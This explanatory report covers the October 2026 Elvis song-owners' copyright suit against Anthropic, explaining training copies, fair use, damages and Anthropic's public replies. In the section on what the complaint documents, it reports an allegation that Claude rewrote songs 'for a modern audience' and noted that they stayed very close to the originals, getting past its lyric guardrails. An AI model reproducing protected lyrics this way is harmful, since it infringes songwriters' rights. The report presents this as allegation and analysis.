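# Anthropic's defense of training Claude on song lyrics after the October 2026 Elvis lawsuit

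## What does US copyright law say about copying songs to train an AI?

On October 23, 2026, seven plaintiffs who say they own or control the rights to 274 songs that Elvis Presley recorded sued Anthropic in federal court in California. Anthropic is the American company behind Claude, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is a program that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. As Popular AI reported in *Elvis Presley’s songs put Claude’s training under legal scrutiny* (2026), the plaintiffs accuse the company of copying lyrics to develop Claude, keeping unauthorized copies and producing infringing text. Anthropic disputes the claims, and has argued its side at much greater length in earlier lawsuits, two from music publishers and one from book authors. Those arguments rest on a few rules about what counts as copying a song, who counts as the copier, and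 when the law permits an unauthorized copy.

### Two copyrights in one song

A recorded song has two copyrights, one for the composition (the music and any words) and one for the sound recording (a particular recorded performance). The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* identifies the composer and lyricist as the composition's authors, and the performers, the record producer or both as the recording's authors. A compact disc contains both works, and different owners often license them.

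The claims over the Presley songs concern compositions, many of which Presley may not have helped write. Someone who types out the words of "Can't Help Falling in Love" copies part of the composition but not any recording of Presley's voice. A chatbot that produces only text can therefore infringe the copyright in a song.

The owner of a composition has exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce the work and to prepare derivative works such as translations and adaptations. To make out a case of infringement, the owner must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work.

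### From a lyric page to a chatbot's answer

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) traces how developers turn web pages into training material and where they make copies in the process. One such page might post a song's lyrics with the writers' names and a copyright notice at the bottom. The Office registers copyrights and advises Congress, but its report does not bind any court.

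The copying begins with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and saves them. A developer can run its own crawler or download someone else's archive, such as Common Crawl, a free repository of more than 250 billion pages. Either way, the developer has a copy of the lyric page on its own storage. Developers often describe such material as "publicly available", which may mean only that it was on the internet. The phrase does not mean that the owner agreed to the copying.

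The saved page is mostly code, menus, "next" buttons and like counts, which aren't useful for training. Software extracts the words and writes them to a new file, making another copy in another format. Cleaning tools then remove repetitive text, and can remove the writers' names and the copyright notice along with it.

Next, filters discard pages that look low in quality, explicit or mislabeled, and remove duplicates. Some copies of a popular song's lyrics can survive this step, because many sites may carry them with small differences in spelling or layout. The developer then merges the remaining pages with books, encyclopedias and other sources into one large dataset. Some developers give favored sources extra weight by including the same document several times. By this stage the lyric may exist in the raw archive, the cleaned text and a filtered subset, and more than once in the final dataset.

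For training, the developer copies the dataset to fast storage, and software loads it into memory in batches. By then the text has become a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares them with the actual next token. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. The copies in memory are short-lived, and the law counts a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". The federal appeals court for the western states once held that software loaded into memory long enough for a technician to diagnose errors was a copy. The appeals court in New York held that a television stream passing through a buffer for 1.2 seconds at a time was not. Whether the copies in memory count may matter little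 in practice, since the developer has already made longer-lasting ones.

Whether the finished weights contain a copy is much more contested. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as large strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. Rights holders pointed to models that produce near-verbatim passages on request, which researchers call memorization. The Office takes a middle position. If a model can produce a close match to a training text without the user supplying the words, the Office reasons, the text must exist in some form in the weights, and there is a strong argument that copying the weights also copies the text. In the Office's view, copying the weights does not infringe works that the model has not memorized. One study found that an open model called GPT-J had memorized at least 1 percent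 of a dataset of more than 200 million documents. Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data, so a widely posted lyric is presumably at greater risk than an obscure one.

Releasing a model involves putting it on servers, which copies the weights again. Anthropic keeps control of its weights and gives users access over the internet, while some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Anthropic also uses guardrails, which are filters and further training intended to stop the model from reproducing protected lyrics, though the Copyright Office considers no guardrail infallible.

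When a user asks for a song and the lyrics appear on the screen, that output is a new copy. If the model has reworked the lyrics, the output may be an unauthorized adaptation. But the lyrics may not have come from training, because the user may have pasted them into the request or the system may have fetched them from a website while composing its answer. Lyrics on the screen are evidence that copying occurred somewhere, but establishing where requires prompts, logs and datasets.

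After training, a developer may keep the raw archive or the dataset for future models, and public reporting suggests that major developers often do. Deleting these copies would not undo the earlier copying. Keeping them raises a further copyright question, because storing texts indefinitely for general purposes is a different use from keeping a file for a single training run.

### Fair use

US law permits some unauthorized copying as fair use. Congress wrote this old judge-made doctrine into the copyright act in 1976, in section 107, *Limitations on exclusive rights* in the U.S. Code. The section gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of purposes that can qualify, and directs courts to consider at least four factors:

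1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the fair use factors together, with no formula for reaching a result. The House committee behind the 1976 act thought a general definition of fair use was impossible and left each case to "be decided on its own facts". Once a copyright owner has shown infringement, the defendant must prove that the use was fair.

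Most of the argument about AI training concerns the first factor. The leading modern authority on it is the Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1981 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of the musician Prince, and Andy Warhol later made a series of pictures from it. In 2016, after Prince died, Warhol's foundation licensed one of the pictures to a magazine publisher for the cover of a commemorative issue. The publisher paid the foundation $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol's picture was "transformative" because it gave the photograph a new meaning by showing Prince as an icon rather than as a vulnerable man.

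The Court held, seven to two, that the first factor favored Goldsmith. It considered only the use she had challenged, the 2016 license, and expressed no view on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the picture. The same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. In 2016 both images were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation was selling its image commercially. Because the purposes were so similar, a new meaning was not enough for the foundation to win on that factor.

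According to the Court, a use is transformative if it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. Courts must weigh the degree of difference against the commercial nature of the use. The difference must also be greater than what makes something a derivative work. A film adaptation, for example, changes a novel a great deal, but the filmmaker still needs a license.

The Court said the first factor also relates to whether the copying is justified, in a broad or a narrow sense. Broadly, a distinct purpose justifies copying because it adds to public knowledge or culture without weakening the incentive to create. More narrowly, a user may be justified because the new purpose reasonably requires the copying. The Court's example was the rap group 2 Live Crew's version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The first factor depended on the group's parody of Orbison's song, not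 on its new words and genre, because a parody has to imitate its target. A musician who merely finds a sample of someone else's song helpful has no such reason to copy it. The narrow kind of justification matters most where the two purposes are similar, or where wide circulation of the new work could displace the old one. Anthropic and the music publishers disagree about how this applies to training.

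In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court ruled only on the first fair use factor. The justices noted that a use that does badly on that factor could still be fair if it does well on market effect.

### The four factors applied to one lyric

Suppose a critic writes an essay for a commercial music magazine arguing that a well-known love song is really about fear. The critic quotes six of the song's twenty-four lines and comments on each.

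The magazine is a business, which counts against it under the first factor, but the critic quotes the lines to criticize them, and it is hard to criticize a lyric's wording without reproducing some of it. The Supreme Court said much the same about book reviews, though it added that even they are not presumed fair. On balance the first factor favors the magazine. The second favors the songwriter, since copyright may protect artistic work more strongly than functional work. The third depends on which lines the critic chose. Six lines are a quarter of the lyric, but if they include the chorus, they may be the part people know the song by. Under the fourth, few readers would buy the essay in place of a lyric sheet. The magazine would probably win.

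If the magazine printed all twenty-four lines without comment on a decorative page in a special issue on love songs, it would probably lose a copyright suit. It would be using the entire lyric for the same purpose as a licensed lyric page, giving readers words to read and enjoy, without paying a fee that the songwriter could have charged.

The critic in the story also made a third copy, typing the whole lyric into a private file of notes before writing the essay. That file is a separate use, and a court would ask whether the essay required it and whether it harmed the songwriter's market. Training copies are also complete copies that the public does not see, but they are made on a much larger scale, and the finished model might reproduce them.

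### Kinds of claim

Direct infringement means that the defendant itself made the copy. Courts also require volition, meaning that the defendant must have caused the copying and not merely supplied a system that others use. In the usual example, a customer who uses a shop's self-service photocopier makes the copy, not the shop. Volition is seldom an issue when a developer builds its own dataset, but it becomes one when a chatbot produces a lyric at a user's request.

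The shop might still face a claim of secondary infringement, which is liability for someone else's direct infringement. The two main forms are contributory infringement, which means knowingly and intentionally bringing about or assisting the infringement, and vicarious infringement, which means profiting from it while having the right and ability to stop it. For either one, the plaintiff has to show that some user directly infringed.

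Two further claims come from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 and concern conduct around a work more than the copying itself. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a protected work, for example by breaking encryption. Section 1202 protects copyright management information, such as titles, writers' names and notices. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant removed this information intentionally, and knew or had reason to know that the removal would help or hide an infringement. The lost footer of the lyric page is therefore not a violation by itself.

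### Money and procedure

A copyright owner who wins can claim actual losses and the infringer's profits, or can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Section 504 of the U.S. Code (2025) sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, as the court considers just. If the owner proves that the infringement was willful, the court may award up to $150,000 per work. Damages are counted by work, so a thousand copies of one lyric count once. For 274 songs, the range is $205,500 to $8.22 million, or up to $41.1 million if every infringement was willful. The owners of the Elvis songs seek $41.1 million. A court can also order the destruction of infringing copies, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*.

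A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out facts the plaintiff alleges but has not yet proved. Because outsiders cannot see a developer's training data, plaintiffs in AI cases plead some facts "on information and belief", meaning that they have grounds to believe them but no first-hand knowledge. Popular AI notes that the Elvis complaint does this in part. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they add up to a plausible claim, so a claim can survive this stage without proof.

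The parties then exchange documents and question witnesses. After that, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, which the judge can grant if no fact that matters to the outcome is genuinely in dispute. Judges often consider fair use at this stage because the two sides may agree on what the defendant did and disagree only on whether the law allows it.

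## What do the owners of the Elvis songs accuse Anthropic of?

The owners of the Elvis songs accuse Anthropic of copying their lyrics from the web and from pirated books, keeping the copies in a permanent library, and running a chatbot that still produces near-copies of the songs. These accusations make up one claim of direct copyright infringement. The plaintiffs also bring two claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, alleging that Anthropic got past logins and paywalls to reach lyrics and that it removed copyright management information. PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright cases against AI companies, summarizes the 28-page complaint in *Elvis song owners' complaint against Anthropic is now public* (2026) and labels all of it an allegation.

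### The plaintiffs and their songs

One plaintiff is ABG EPE IP LLC, a unit of Authentic Brands Group, a licensing company that controls Presley's name and likeness. Most press reports name only the parent company. PayAuthors lists the other plaintiffs as Abilene Music, Raleigh Music Publishing, the Luigi Creatore and Aberbach family trusts, and Jason Simeon Aberbach.

The family names come from the songs' writers and publishers, who held the copyrights. Luigi Creatore was one of the three writers of "Can't Help Falling in Love", and the brothers Jean and Julian Aberbach ran Hill and Range, a publishing house that supplied much of what Presley recorded. Singing the songs gave Presley no share in the copyrights.

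Some of the coverage is imprecise about who is suing and over what. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic sued for allegedly stealing from The King* gives the plaintiff as "the Elvis Presley estate". Bot Mutiny's *Elvis Presley Estate Licensor Sues Anthropic Over Songs* (2026) describes Authentic Brands Group as the owner of Presley's music, which would mean the other six plaintiffs had no claim. World IP Review's *Elvis Presley rightsholders claim Anthropic copied “iconic” collection* mentions the music companies and individuals but refers to 274 "tracks", which suggests recordings, although the suit concerns only compositions. These range from hits such as "All Shook Up" and "A Little Less Conversation" to little-known songs.

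The plaintiffs' lead lawyer is Richard Busch, who represented Marvin Gaye's family against Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams over the song "Blurred Lines". In *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission*, Kreps (2026) compares the two suits because Busch argued in both that the defendants had made unlicensed derivative works. That theory matters for a chatbot, which may reword a lyric without repeating it. Busch writes in the complaint that Anthropic built its whole business on "copyright infringement at a scale never seen before".

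The plaintiffs filed in the San Jose division of the Northern District of California (case number 5:26-cv-12473). Judge Eumi Lee is hearing the first publishers' case there, which Universal, Concord and ABKCO brought in October 2023 over the lyrics of 499 songs. Early reports on the Elvis suit do not name its judge. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music also sued Anthropic in San Jose, in August 2026. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Benjamin Mann as defendants alongside the company. The Elvis plaintiffs sued only the company.

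### How the lyrics allegedly reached Anthropic

The plaintiffs allege that lyrics entered Anthropic's training data in several ways, and a popular song could have entered in all of them. The simplest is web scraping. Popular AI reports that the plaintiffs point to Common Crawl and to The Pile, a public collection of texts that researchers assembled for training language models.

They also cite a dataset of YouTube subtitles. The music publishers made the same allegation in January 2026, in their second suit against Anthropic. PPC Land's *Music publishers sue Anthropic for 3 billion over pirated songs* explains that The Pile includes such a dataset, and that a video's closed captions can capture the words of a song. If someone uploads a cover of "Don't Be Cruel" with captions, a developer can copy the lyrics as text without using a lyrics site.

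The plaintiffs also say Anthropic used file-sharing software to download pirated books from Library Genesis, an online pirate library, and that some of these books contain the lyrics. A songbook or a biography might well print them. The plaintiffs base the downloading claim on the judge's rulings and Anthropic's own filings in the authors' case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

Licensed lyrics sites and streaming services pay for the right to show lyrics, and some put them behind a login, a paywall or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic circumvented these and similar measures, in violation of section 1201 of the Copyright Act. This claim doesn't depend on what Anthropic did with the lyrics afterwards. The plaintiffs also allege that Anthropic removed identifying information from the lyrics it took, in violation of section 1202.

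### Three kinds of copy in one claim

The infringement claim covers training copies, stored copies and outputs, and the plaintiffs could win on one and lose on another.

They also allege that Anthropic put the scraped lyrics into a central library, a general collection that it keeps permanently and draws on for training. They have a good reason to plead this separately. In June 2025 the judge in the authors' case ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated books and keeping them indefinitely in a central library was not. If a court took the same view of lyrics, the Elvis plaintiffs could lose on training and still recover damages for copies that Anthropic obtained from pirate sources and kept. The claim would be harder to win for lyrics taken from open web pages, since the judge objected to a library of pirated books.

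The plaintiffs also allege that each new Claude model contains unauthorized copies. The music publishers make a similar argument in their second suit, saying that Anthropic trains every new model from scratch on newly copied text. More models would not raise the statutory damages, but an order to destroy copies could extend to every model that contains one.

The plaintiffs' broadest accusation is that Claude has produced infringing versions of "virtually every song from every catalog available on the internet". Nobody could prove that, but the plaintiffs need to prove infringement only of songs they own. They also say that the guardrails Anthropic added after other rights holders sued it don't work. As an example, the complaint says that Claude, when asked to recreate certain songs "for a modern audience", did so and then commented that its versions "keep landing very close to the originals"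 and that they reused the same hooks with light rewording.

### How much money is at stake?

For infringement, the plaintiffs seek the top rate for willful infringement, $150,000 per song. The references to guardrails and earlier lawsuits presumably serve to show willfulness, since a company that carries on after rights holders have sued it has trouble pleading ignorance. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act has its own scale of damages, in section 1203 of the copyright act. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation concerning copyright management information. Assuming one violation of each kind per song, the sums are:

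| Claim | Range per song | 274 songs at the minimum | 274 songs at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | $750 to $150,000 | $205,500 | $41,100,000 |
| Circumventing access controls | $200 to $2,500 | $54,800 | $685,000 |
| Removing copyright management information | $2,500 to $25,000 | $685,000 | $6,850,000 |
| All three | | $945,300 | $48,635,000 |

Press reports give different totals mostly because they count different claims in this table. Kreps gives roughly $41 million and Euronews' *Why are Elvis Presley rightsholders suing AI company Anthropic?* (2026) gives more than $40 million, which both fit the infringement claim alone. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* gives "nearly $50 million", which fits all three claims. The A.V. Club multiplies 274 songs by $150,000 and gets about $41.5 million, but the correct product is $41.1 million.

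These figures are all maximums. If the plaintiffs won on every claim but could not prove willful infringement, the cap of $30,000 per song would lower the maximum total to about $15.8 million. In theory, the total could also be higher, because the damages for circumvention and removal depend on the number of violations, not the number of works. A plaintiff who proved that Anthropic had stripped the same credit from many copies might ask for more than one award.

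The suit is much smaller than the publishers' second case. PPC Land counts 20,517 compositions in that case, about 75 times as many as in this one. At $150,000 each, they would come to almost $3.1 billion.

### What else do the plaintiffs want?

The plaintiffs also ask for an injunction, their costs and an accounting of the relevant training materials. The accounting could be very useful to them, because Anthropic would have to disclose what it copied and from where.

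They also want the court to impound or destroy the copies they consider unauthorized. An engineer can search a raw archive or a cleaned dataset for a lyric and delete it. But the plaintiffs say the models contain copies too, and according to Popular AI, their request could cover "model infrastructure" as well as datasets. Removing "All Shook Up" from a model is harder because any trace of the song is spread across weights that the model also uses for other things. Full compliance might mean retiring the model or training a replacement without the songs, and either would probably cost Anthropic far more than $48.6 million.

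Such an order looks unlikely at this stage. The plaintiffs would first have to show that a particular model contains their lyrics, which under the Copyright Office's reasoning means showing that the model has memorized them. Even then, a judge could choose a narrower remedy, such as better filters.

### What does the complaint document, and what does it only assert?

The best-documented part of the accusation comes from the authors' case, where Anthropic had to hand over records. Those records concern how the company acquired and kept pirated books, but they do not establish that any of the books contained a Presley lyric. To use them for "Don't Be Cruel", the plaintiffs would need to name a book that prints the song and find that book among Anthropic's downloads.

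The evidence on web datasets is weaker. The YouTube subtitles reportedly contain some of the songs on the plaintiffs' list, which can be checked because the dataset is public. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that Anthropic obtained a version that included the song, and that the lyric survived filtering and went into the training data of a particular Claude model. They plead part of this on information and belief. Anthropic holds the records that could settle it: what it acquired, how it processed the text, snapshots of its datasets, and its training logs. If Anthropic downloaded a lyric and then filtered it out, the download would still be a copy, but the plaintiffs could not say that Claude had learned from it.

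Popular AI points out that the list of 274 compositions shows which copyrights the plaintiffs assert, not which songs someone has found in Claude's training data. Headlines about Anthropic "training on 274 songs" present the scope of the suit as a finding about the training data.

The allegations about Claude's outputs are the weakest in the complaint. It reportedly includes no Claude output that copies a Presley song and takes its examples from other suits. The songs rewritten "for a modern audience" come from a complaint by another music publisher, Round Hill. They may show that Claude's guardrails can fail, but they are not evidence that Claude reproduced "Can't Help Falling in Love". The gap is surprising because this is the only part of the case the plaintiffs could have investigated without Anthropic's records, by asking Claude for a lyric and saving the answer. The plaintiffs may be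 holding such outputs back, or Claude may have refused.

Claude's remark about its own rewrites adds little. A language model can't consult a log of its training, and its opinion that two lyrics are close can't replace a court's comparison of the texts. The remark might suggest that Claude had the originals available in some form, depending on the prompt. If the user had pasted in the original lyrics, Claude could have compared them with its rewrites without having trained on them.

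These gaps need not end the suit early, since the plaintiffs can survive a motion to dismiss without proof. They matter more later, when the plaintiffs must prove infringement song by song. Each composition they cannot trace to a copy lowers the maximum award on the infringement claim by $150,000. If they could trace only 100 of the 274, the maximum would fall from $41.1 million to $15 million.

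## What did Anthropic say in reply, and how does that compare with its answers to earlier lyrics suits?

Anthropic's public reply to the Elvis suit was one sentence: "We disagree with the claims and intend to defend this case fully." The plaintiffs filed on a Friday, and a company representative responded to The New York Times that Sunday, October 25, according to WPXI's *Owners of Elvis Presley’s music sue Anthropic over use of songs* (2026). PayAuthors' *Elvis Presley's rights holders sue Anthropic over 274 songs* (2026) notes that NBC News also received a reply, as did Pitchfork, which Popular AI cites. The Los Angeles Times reported a response too.

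In all these accounts, Anthropic says only that it disagrees with the suit and will fight it. It probably sent every newsroom the same sentence, and no outlet appears to have received a longer reply. Kreps's Monday article in Rolling Stone quotes the complaint at length but includes no reply from Anthropic.

### What the reply leaves open

In the sentence that reporters quoted, Anthropic did not mention fair use, lyrics, its guardrails or where it got its data. It also did not indicate whether it disputes the plaintiffs' facts or only their view of the law, so a company could have made the same statement whether it had never copied "Don't Be Cruel" or had copied the lyric many times and believed the law allowed it.

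A company that denied copying a song could rely on the plaintiffs failing to trace it to a dataset, while one that admitted copying it would have to prove fair use. Anthropic can make both arguments, because federal procedure lets a defendant deny copying a song and also argue that any copying was fair.

Anthropic's reported reply about the Elvis songs did not include the fair use argument, though articles about lyrics suits often add it as background. When the music company BMG sued Anthropic in March 2026, Brittain (2026) said in a Reuters report that AI companies consider their use of copyrighted material fair because they transform it into something new. This accurately describes the industry's position, but it was not a comment from Anthropic on BMG's suit. Popular AI likewise explains the fair use ruling in the authors' case, which Anthropic did not cite in its reported reply.

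Anthropic will almost certainly plead fair use against the Elvis plaintiffs eventually. It makes the same argument in the first publishers' case, where the publishers want Judge Lee to reject it for all 499 songs, as PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports. Anthropic and the publishers argued before her on October 21, two days before the Elvis plaintiffs sued.

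### The other suits over lyrics

Music companies have brought at least seven suits against Anthropic over lyrics. Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed the first in Nashville on October 18, 2023, and an Anthropic spokesperson did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to Radio X. The complaint covered at least 500 songs, according to Brittain's *Music publishers sue AI company Anthropic over song lyrics*. The case later moved to California and now covers 499 songs.

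The same publishers sued again in January 2026. GigaLaw's *Music Publishers Sue Anthropic for Misusing Songs to Train Claude* reports that they accused Anthropic of pirating more than 700 works and infringing thousands more. BMG sued in March. Anthropic did not immediately comment to Reuters on that suit, and Fine Day Radio's *Music Publisher BMG Takes AI Company to Court Over Song Lyrics* says the company had not responded by Wednesday, March 18.

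Round Hill, an independent publisher, sued Anthropic on August 17 and listed 500 works, which PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music sues Anthropic* (2026) describes as a representative sample. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell filed their suit on August 28, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026). Hong (2026), in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*, puts the number of songs in that suit at "tens of thousands".

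Reservoir, another independent publisher, sued Anthropic on October 21, 2026, two days before the Elvis plaintiffs did. The 853 compositions in its suit include songs by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna. PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026) noted the next day that Anthropic had not yet responded.

The table gives the suits in order, with the sum each would come to at the top rate of statutory damages for willful infringement.

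| Filed | Plaintiffs | Works | At $150,000 per work | Anthropic's public reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2023 | Universal, Concord, ABKCO | 499 | $74.9 million | No immediate reply |
| January 2026 | Universal, Concord, ABKCO | 20,517 | $3.08 billion | None in GigaLaw's summary |
| March 2026 | BMG | 493 | $74.0 million | No immediate comment |
| August 17, 2026 | Round Hill | 500, as a sample | $75 million for the sample | None in PayAuthors' summary |
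| August 28, 2026 | Sony Music Publishing, Warner Chappell | "Tens of thousands" | $3 billion for every 20,000 songs | Suit is "recycling allegations"; training is fair use; will defend itself "robustly" |
| October 21, 2026 | Reservoir | 853 | $128.0 million | None by the next day |
| October 23, 2026 | Owners of the Elvis songs | 274 | $41.1 million | Disagrees with the claims; will defend the case "fully" |

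The counts are not strictly comparable. Round Hill says its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion, which would take about 6,700 works at $150,000 each, rather than the 500 in its count. BMG gave its 493 works as examples. Adding up the column would also be a mistake, partly because publishers often share ownership of a song, so the same song could appear in more than one suit.

### The longer reply to Sony and Warner

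Anthropic gave its fullest reported answer on Monday, August 31, three days after Sony and Warner sued. Blake Brittain of Reuters quotes a spokesperson who called the suit the third from the same lawyers, presumably counting the two publishers' cases as the first two, and accused them of "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts". The company also promised to defend itself "robustly" and said that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, citing the judge in the authors' case.

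Anthropic was relying on the part of that judge's ruling that favored it, about training. The part that went against it, about the library of pirated books, matters at least as much to Sony and Warner's suit, because they accuse the company of obtaining lyrics and sheet music by torrent, a form of file sharing. They also allege that Claude can reproduce lyrics verbatim, whereas the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. A ruling by one trial judge does not bind another, even in the same court.

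Sony and Warner also drew on the authors' case, but they cited the settlement, arguing in their complaint that $1.5 billion was plainly too little to deter a company of Anthropic's size. The spokesperson's reported answer does not address that argument.

### Could Anthropic accuse the Elvis plaintiffs of recycling?

Richard Busch, the Elvis plaintiffs' lead lawyer, also filed the Round Hill and Reservoir suits, so the Elvis case is his third against Anthropic. All three complaints contain the same three claims. Reservoir and the Elvis plaintiffs both cite Common Crawl, The Pile and its YouTube subtitles, and the book downloads that came to light in the authors' case. They also both allege that one of the latest versions of Claude still copies songs when a user asks it to remake them.

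Some of the wording in the Elvis complaint also appears in a complaint against another company. On the day Reservoir sued Anthropic, it also sued Suno, whose AI generates music. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026) quotes the complaint against Suno, in which Reservoir accuses the company of building its whole business on infringement "at a scale never seen before". Busch uses the same phrase about Anthropic in the Elvis complaint.

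But a complaint's similarity to earlier ones is not a defense to copyright infringement. The owners of "All Shook Up" are not parties to the publishers' cases and cannot collect damages there, so they have to bring their own suit. If Anthropic handled all lyrics much the same way, as the plaintiffs allege, the complaints should look alike. The repetition does show that little of the Elvis complaint is about Elvis songs in particular, which is a fair criticism of its evidence.

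Because the suits overlap, the court could assign them to one judge, or pause a later case while an earlier one resolves a shared question. Reservoir listed the first publishers' case and BMG's suit as related to its own. Any weakness in the shared allegations would also affect every plaintiff who makes them. In early November a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs, though the publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

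### How much should one read into the differences?

The differences between Anthropic's public responses in March, August and October are probably very weak evidence of whether it had an answer to the suits or lost confidence in that answer. They may only reflect when it replied to reporters. Claims Journal (2026) ran an early version of the Reuters story about the Sony and Warner suit, in which Anthropic's spokespeople had not immediately responded to requests for comment that Monday. Later that day, the story included the company's longest known reply to any of these suits. If Reuters had not updated the story, the August suit would look the same as BMG's March suit in the table.

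The plaintiffs also choose the day they sue, so they can prepare a statement in advance, as Reservoir's founder, Golnar Khosrowshahi, evidently did for Music Business Worldwide. A defendant may first see the complaint when a reporter calls about it. Sony and Warner didn't immediately respond to Reuters either, and that isn't a sign that they had no case.

Anthropic had not commented on BMG's suit by Wednesday, March 18, but it had already been defending itself in the first publishers' case for more than two years. The publishers in that case asked Judge Lee for summary judgment on March 23.

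The size of the suits may partly explain the contrast between August and October. Sony and Warner are two of the largest music publishers, could claim billions of dollars, and sued two of Anthropic's founders personally. The Elvis plaintiffs have the shortest list of songs in the table and sued only the company. Anthropic had more reason to argue with Sony and Warner in public, though it may just have decided to say less in October.

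A defendant also has a legal reason to be brief. Plaintiffs can generally use a company's own public statements as evidence against it. If a spokesperson told a reporter that Claude had never trained on "All Shook Up" and the company's records later showed that it had, the Elvis plaintiffs would show the statement to the jury they have asked for. "We disagree with the claims" carries no such risk because it makes no factual claim that anyone could disprove.

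For the same reason, the statement leaves Anthropic free to drop an argument, add one or settle. A promise to defend a case "fully" or "robustly" does not rule out a settlement. Anthropic fought the authors' case as far as a ruling on fair use, then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle it.

### Has Anthropic answered the Elvis complaint in court?

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the Elvis complaint or moved to dismiss it by early December 2026. Popular AI's November 2 account covers the complaint and the press statement but no answer or motion to dismiss.

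That would not be unusual. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant has 21 days to respond after the plaintiffs formally serve the complaint. A defendant that agrees to skip formal service gets 60 days from when the plaintiffs asked it to. If the Elvis plaintiffs asked on the day they sued and Anthropic agreed, it would have until December 22, and the two sides could agree on a later date.

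A formal answer to the complaint would reveal much more than the press statement. Anthropic would have to go through the complaint paragraph by paragraph and admit each allegation, deny it, or state that it lacks the knowledge to do either. Any factual allegation it failed to deny would count as admitted, apart from the amount of damages. It could plausibly plead ignorance about who owns "Can't Help Falling in Love", but not about whether it downloaded books from Library Genesis, since it handed over records on that subject in the authors' case. Anthropic would also have to list its affirmative defenses (reasons it should win even if the plaintiffs' allegations are true), presumably including fair use.

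Anthropic could file a motion to dismiss, which would delay its answer until the judge ruled, possibly months later. The November dismissal in the second publishers' case gives it some reason to try.

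## Why does Anthropic say that training on lyrics is fair use?

Anthropic says that training on lyrics is fair use because it serves a different purpose from the songs themselves. People read and sing lyrics, whereas Anthropic says it used them, mixed into an enormous quantity of other text, to teach a model how language works. It also says that a general-purpose model needs nearly all the text on the public web, that it collected the lyrics along with the rest, and that it had to make complete copies. Anthropic considers whatever Claude later writes for a user to be a separate use.

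Anthropic made these arguments to Judge Lee in the first publishers' case, in a brief of April 20, 2026 and a reply of September 8. The publishers argued the opposite in a motion of March 23 and a reply of August 17. Both sides asked her to decide fair use without a trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists supporting briefs for Anthropic from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a group of copyright professors, and for the publishers from the Recording Industry Association of America and the Authors Guild.

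### Where the argument began

Anthropic took this position on October 30, 2023, within two weeks of the first lyrics suit, in comments on AI training to the U.S. Copyright Office. According to the news report *Facing UMG Lawsuit, Anthropic Tells Copyright Office* (2023), the company called copying protected material for training "quintessentially lawful" and "merely an intermediate step" that extracts unprotectable elements from a whole body of works to create new outputs. Such elements include grammar and common rhymes, like "heart" with "apart".

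Anthropic applied its fair use argument to lyrics in January 2024, when it opposed the publishers' request for an injunction. Anthropic (2024) called training on the lyrics a transformative use under the first factor and argued that the second and third factors, taken together, also supported fair use. TheNigeriaLawyer's *Anthropic hits back at music publishers in AI copyright lawsuit* reports that Anthropic already described lyrics as a minuscule fraction of its training data.

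### Training as a new purpose

Anthropic explained the purpose argument at length in March 2025, when it asked for summary judgment in the authors' case. Anthropic (2025) began by saying that training makes the model's weights reflect how words relate to each other, for example that "dog" goes with "puppy" more than with "smartphone". Anthropic said the finished model does not store the training texts and no longer uses them.

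The company concluded from this, under the first factor, that the copying turns a text into something of a different kind, a software tool, and that the tool does things the text could not do. It wrote that it is "undisputed that Plaintiffs' books cannot write code", which is also true of song lyrics.

Anthropic relied on earlier cases in which courts allowed complete copies that the public never saw. Google scanned millions of library books to build a search tool that displayed only snippets. The game maker Accolade copied Sega's software to find out how to make games that would run on Sega's console. Another company copied students' essays into a system for detecting plagiarism. Anthropic argued that in each case the copies were inputs to a product with a different purpose from the originals. It interpreted *Warhol* as a case about purpose too, since Warhol's picture served the same purpose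 as the photograph, and said that Claude does not serve the same purpose as a book.

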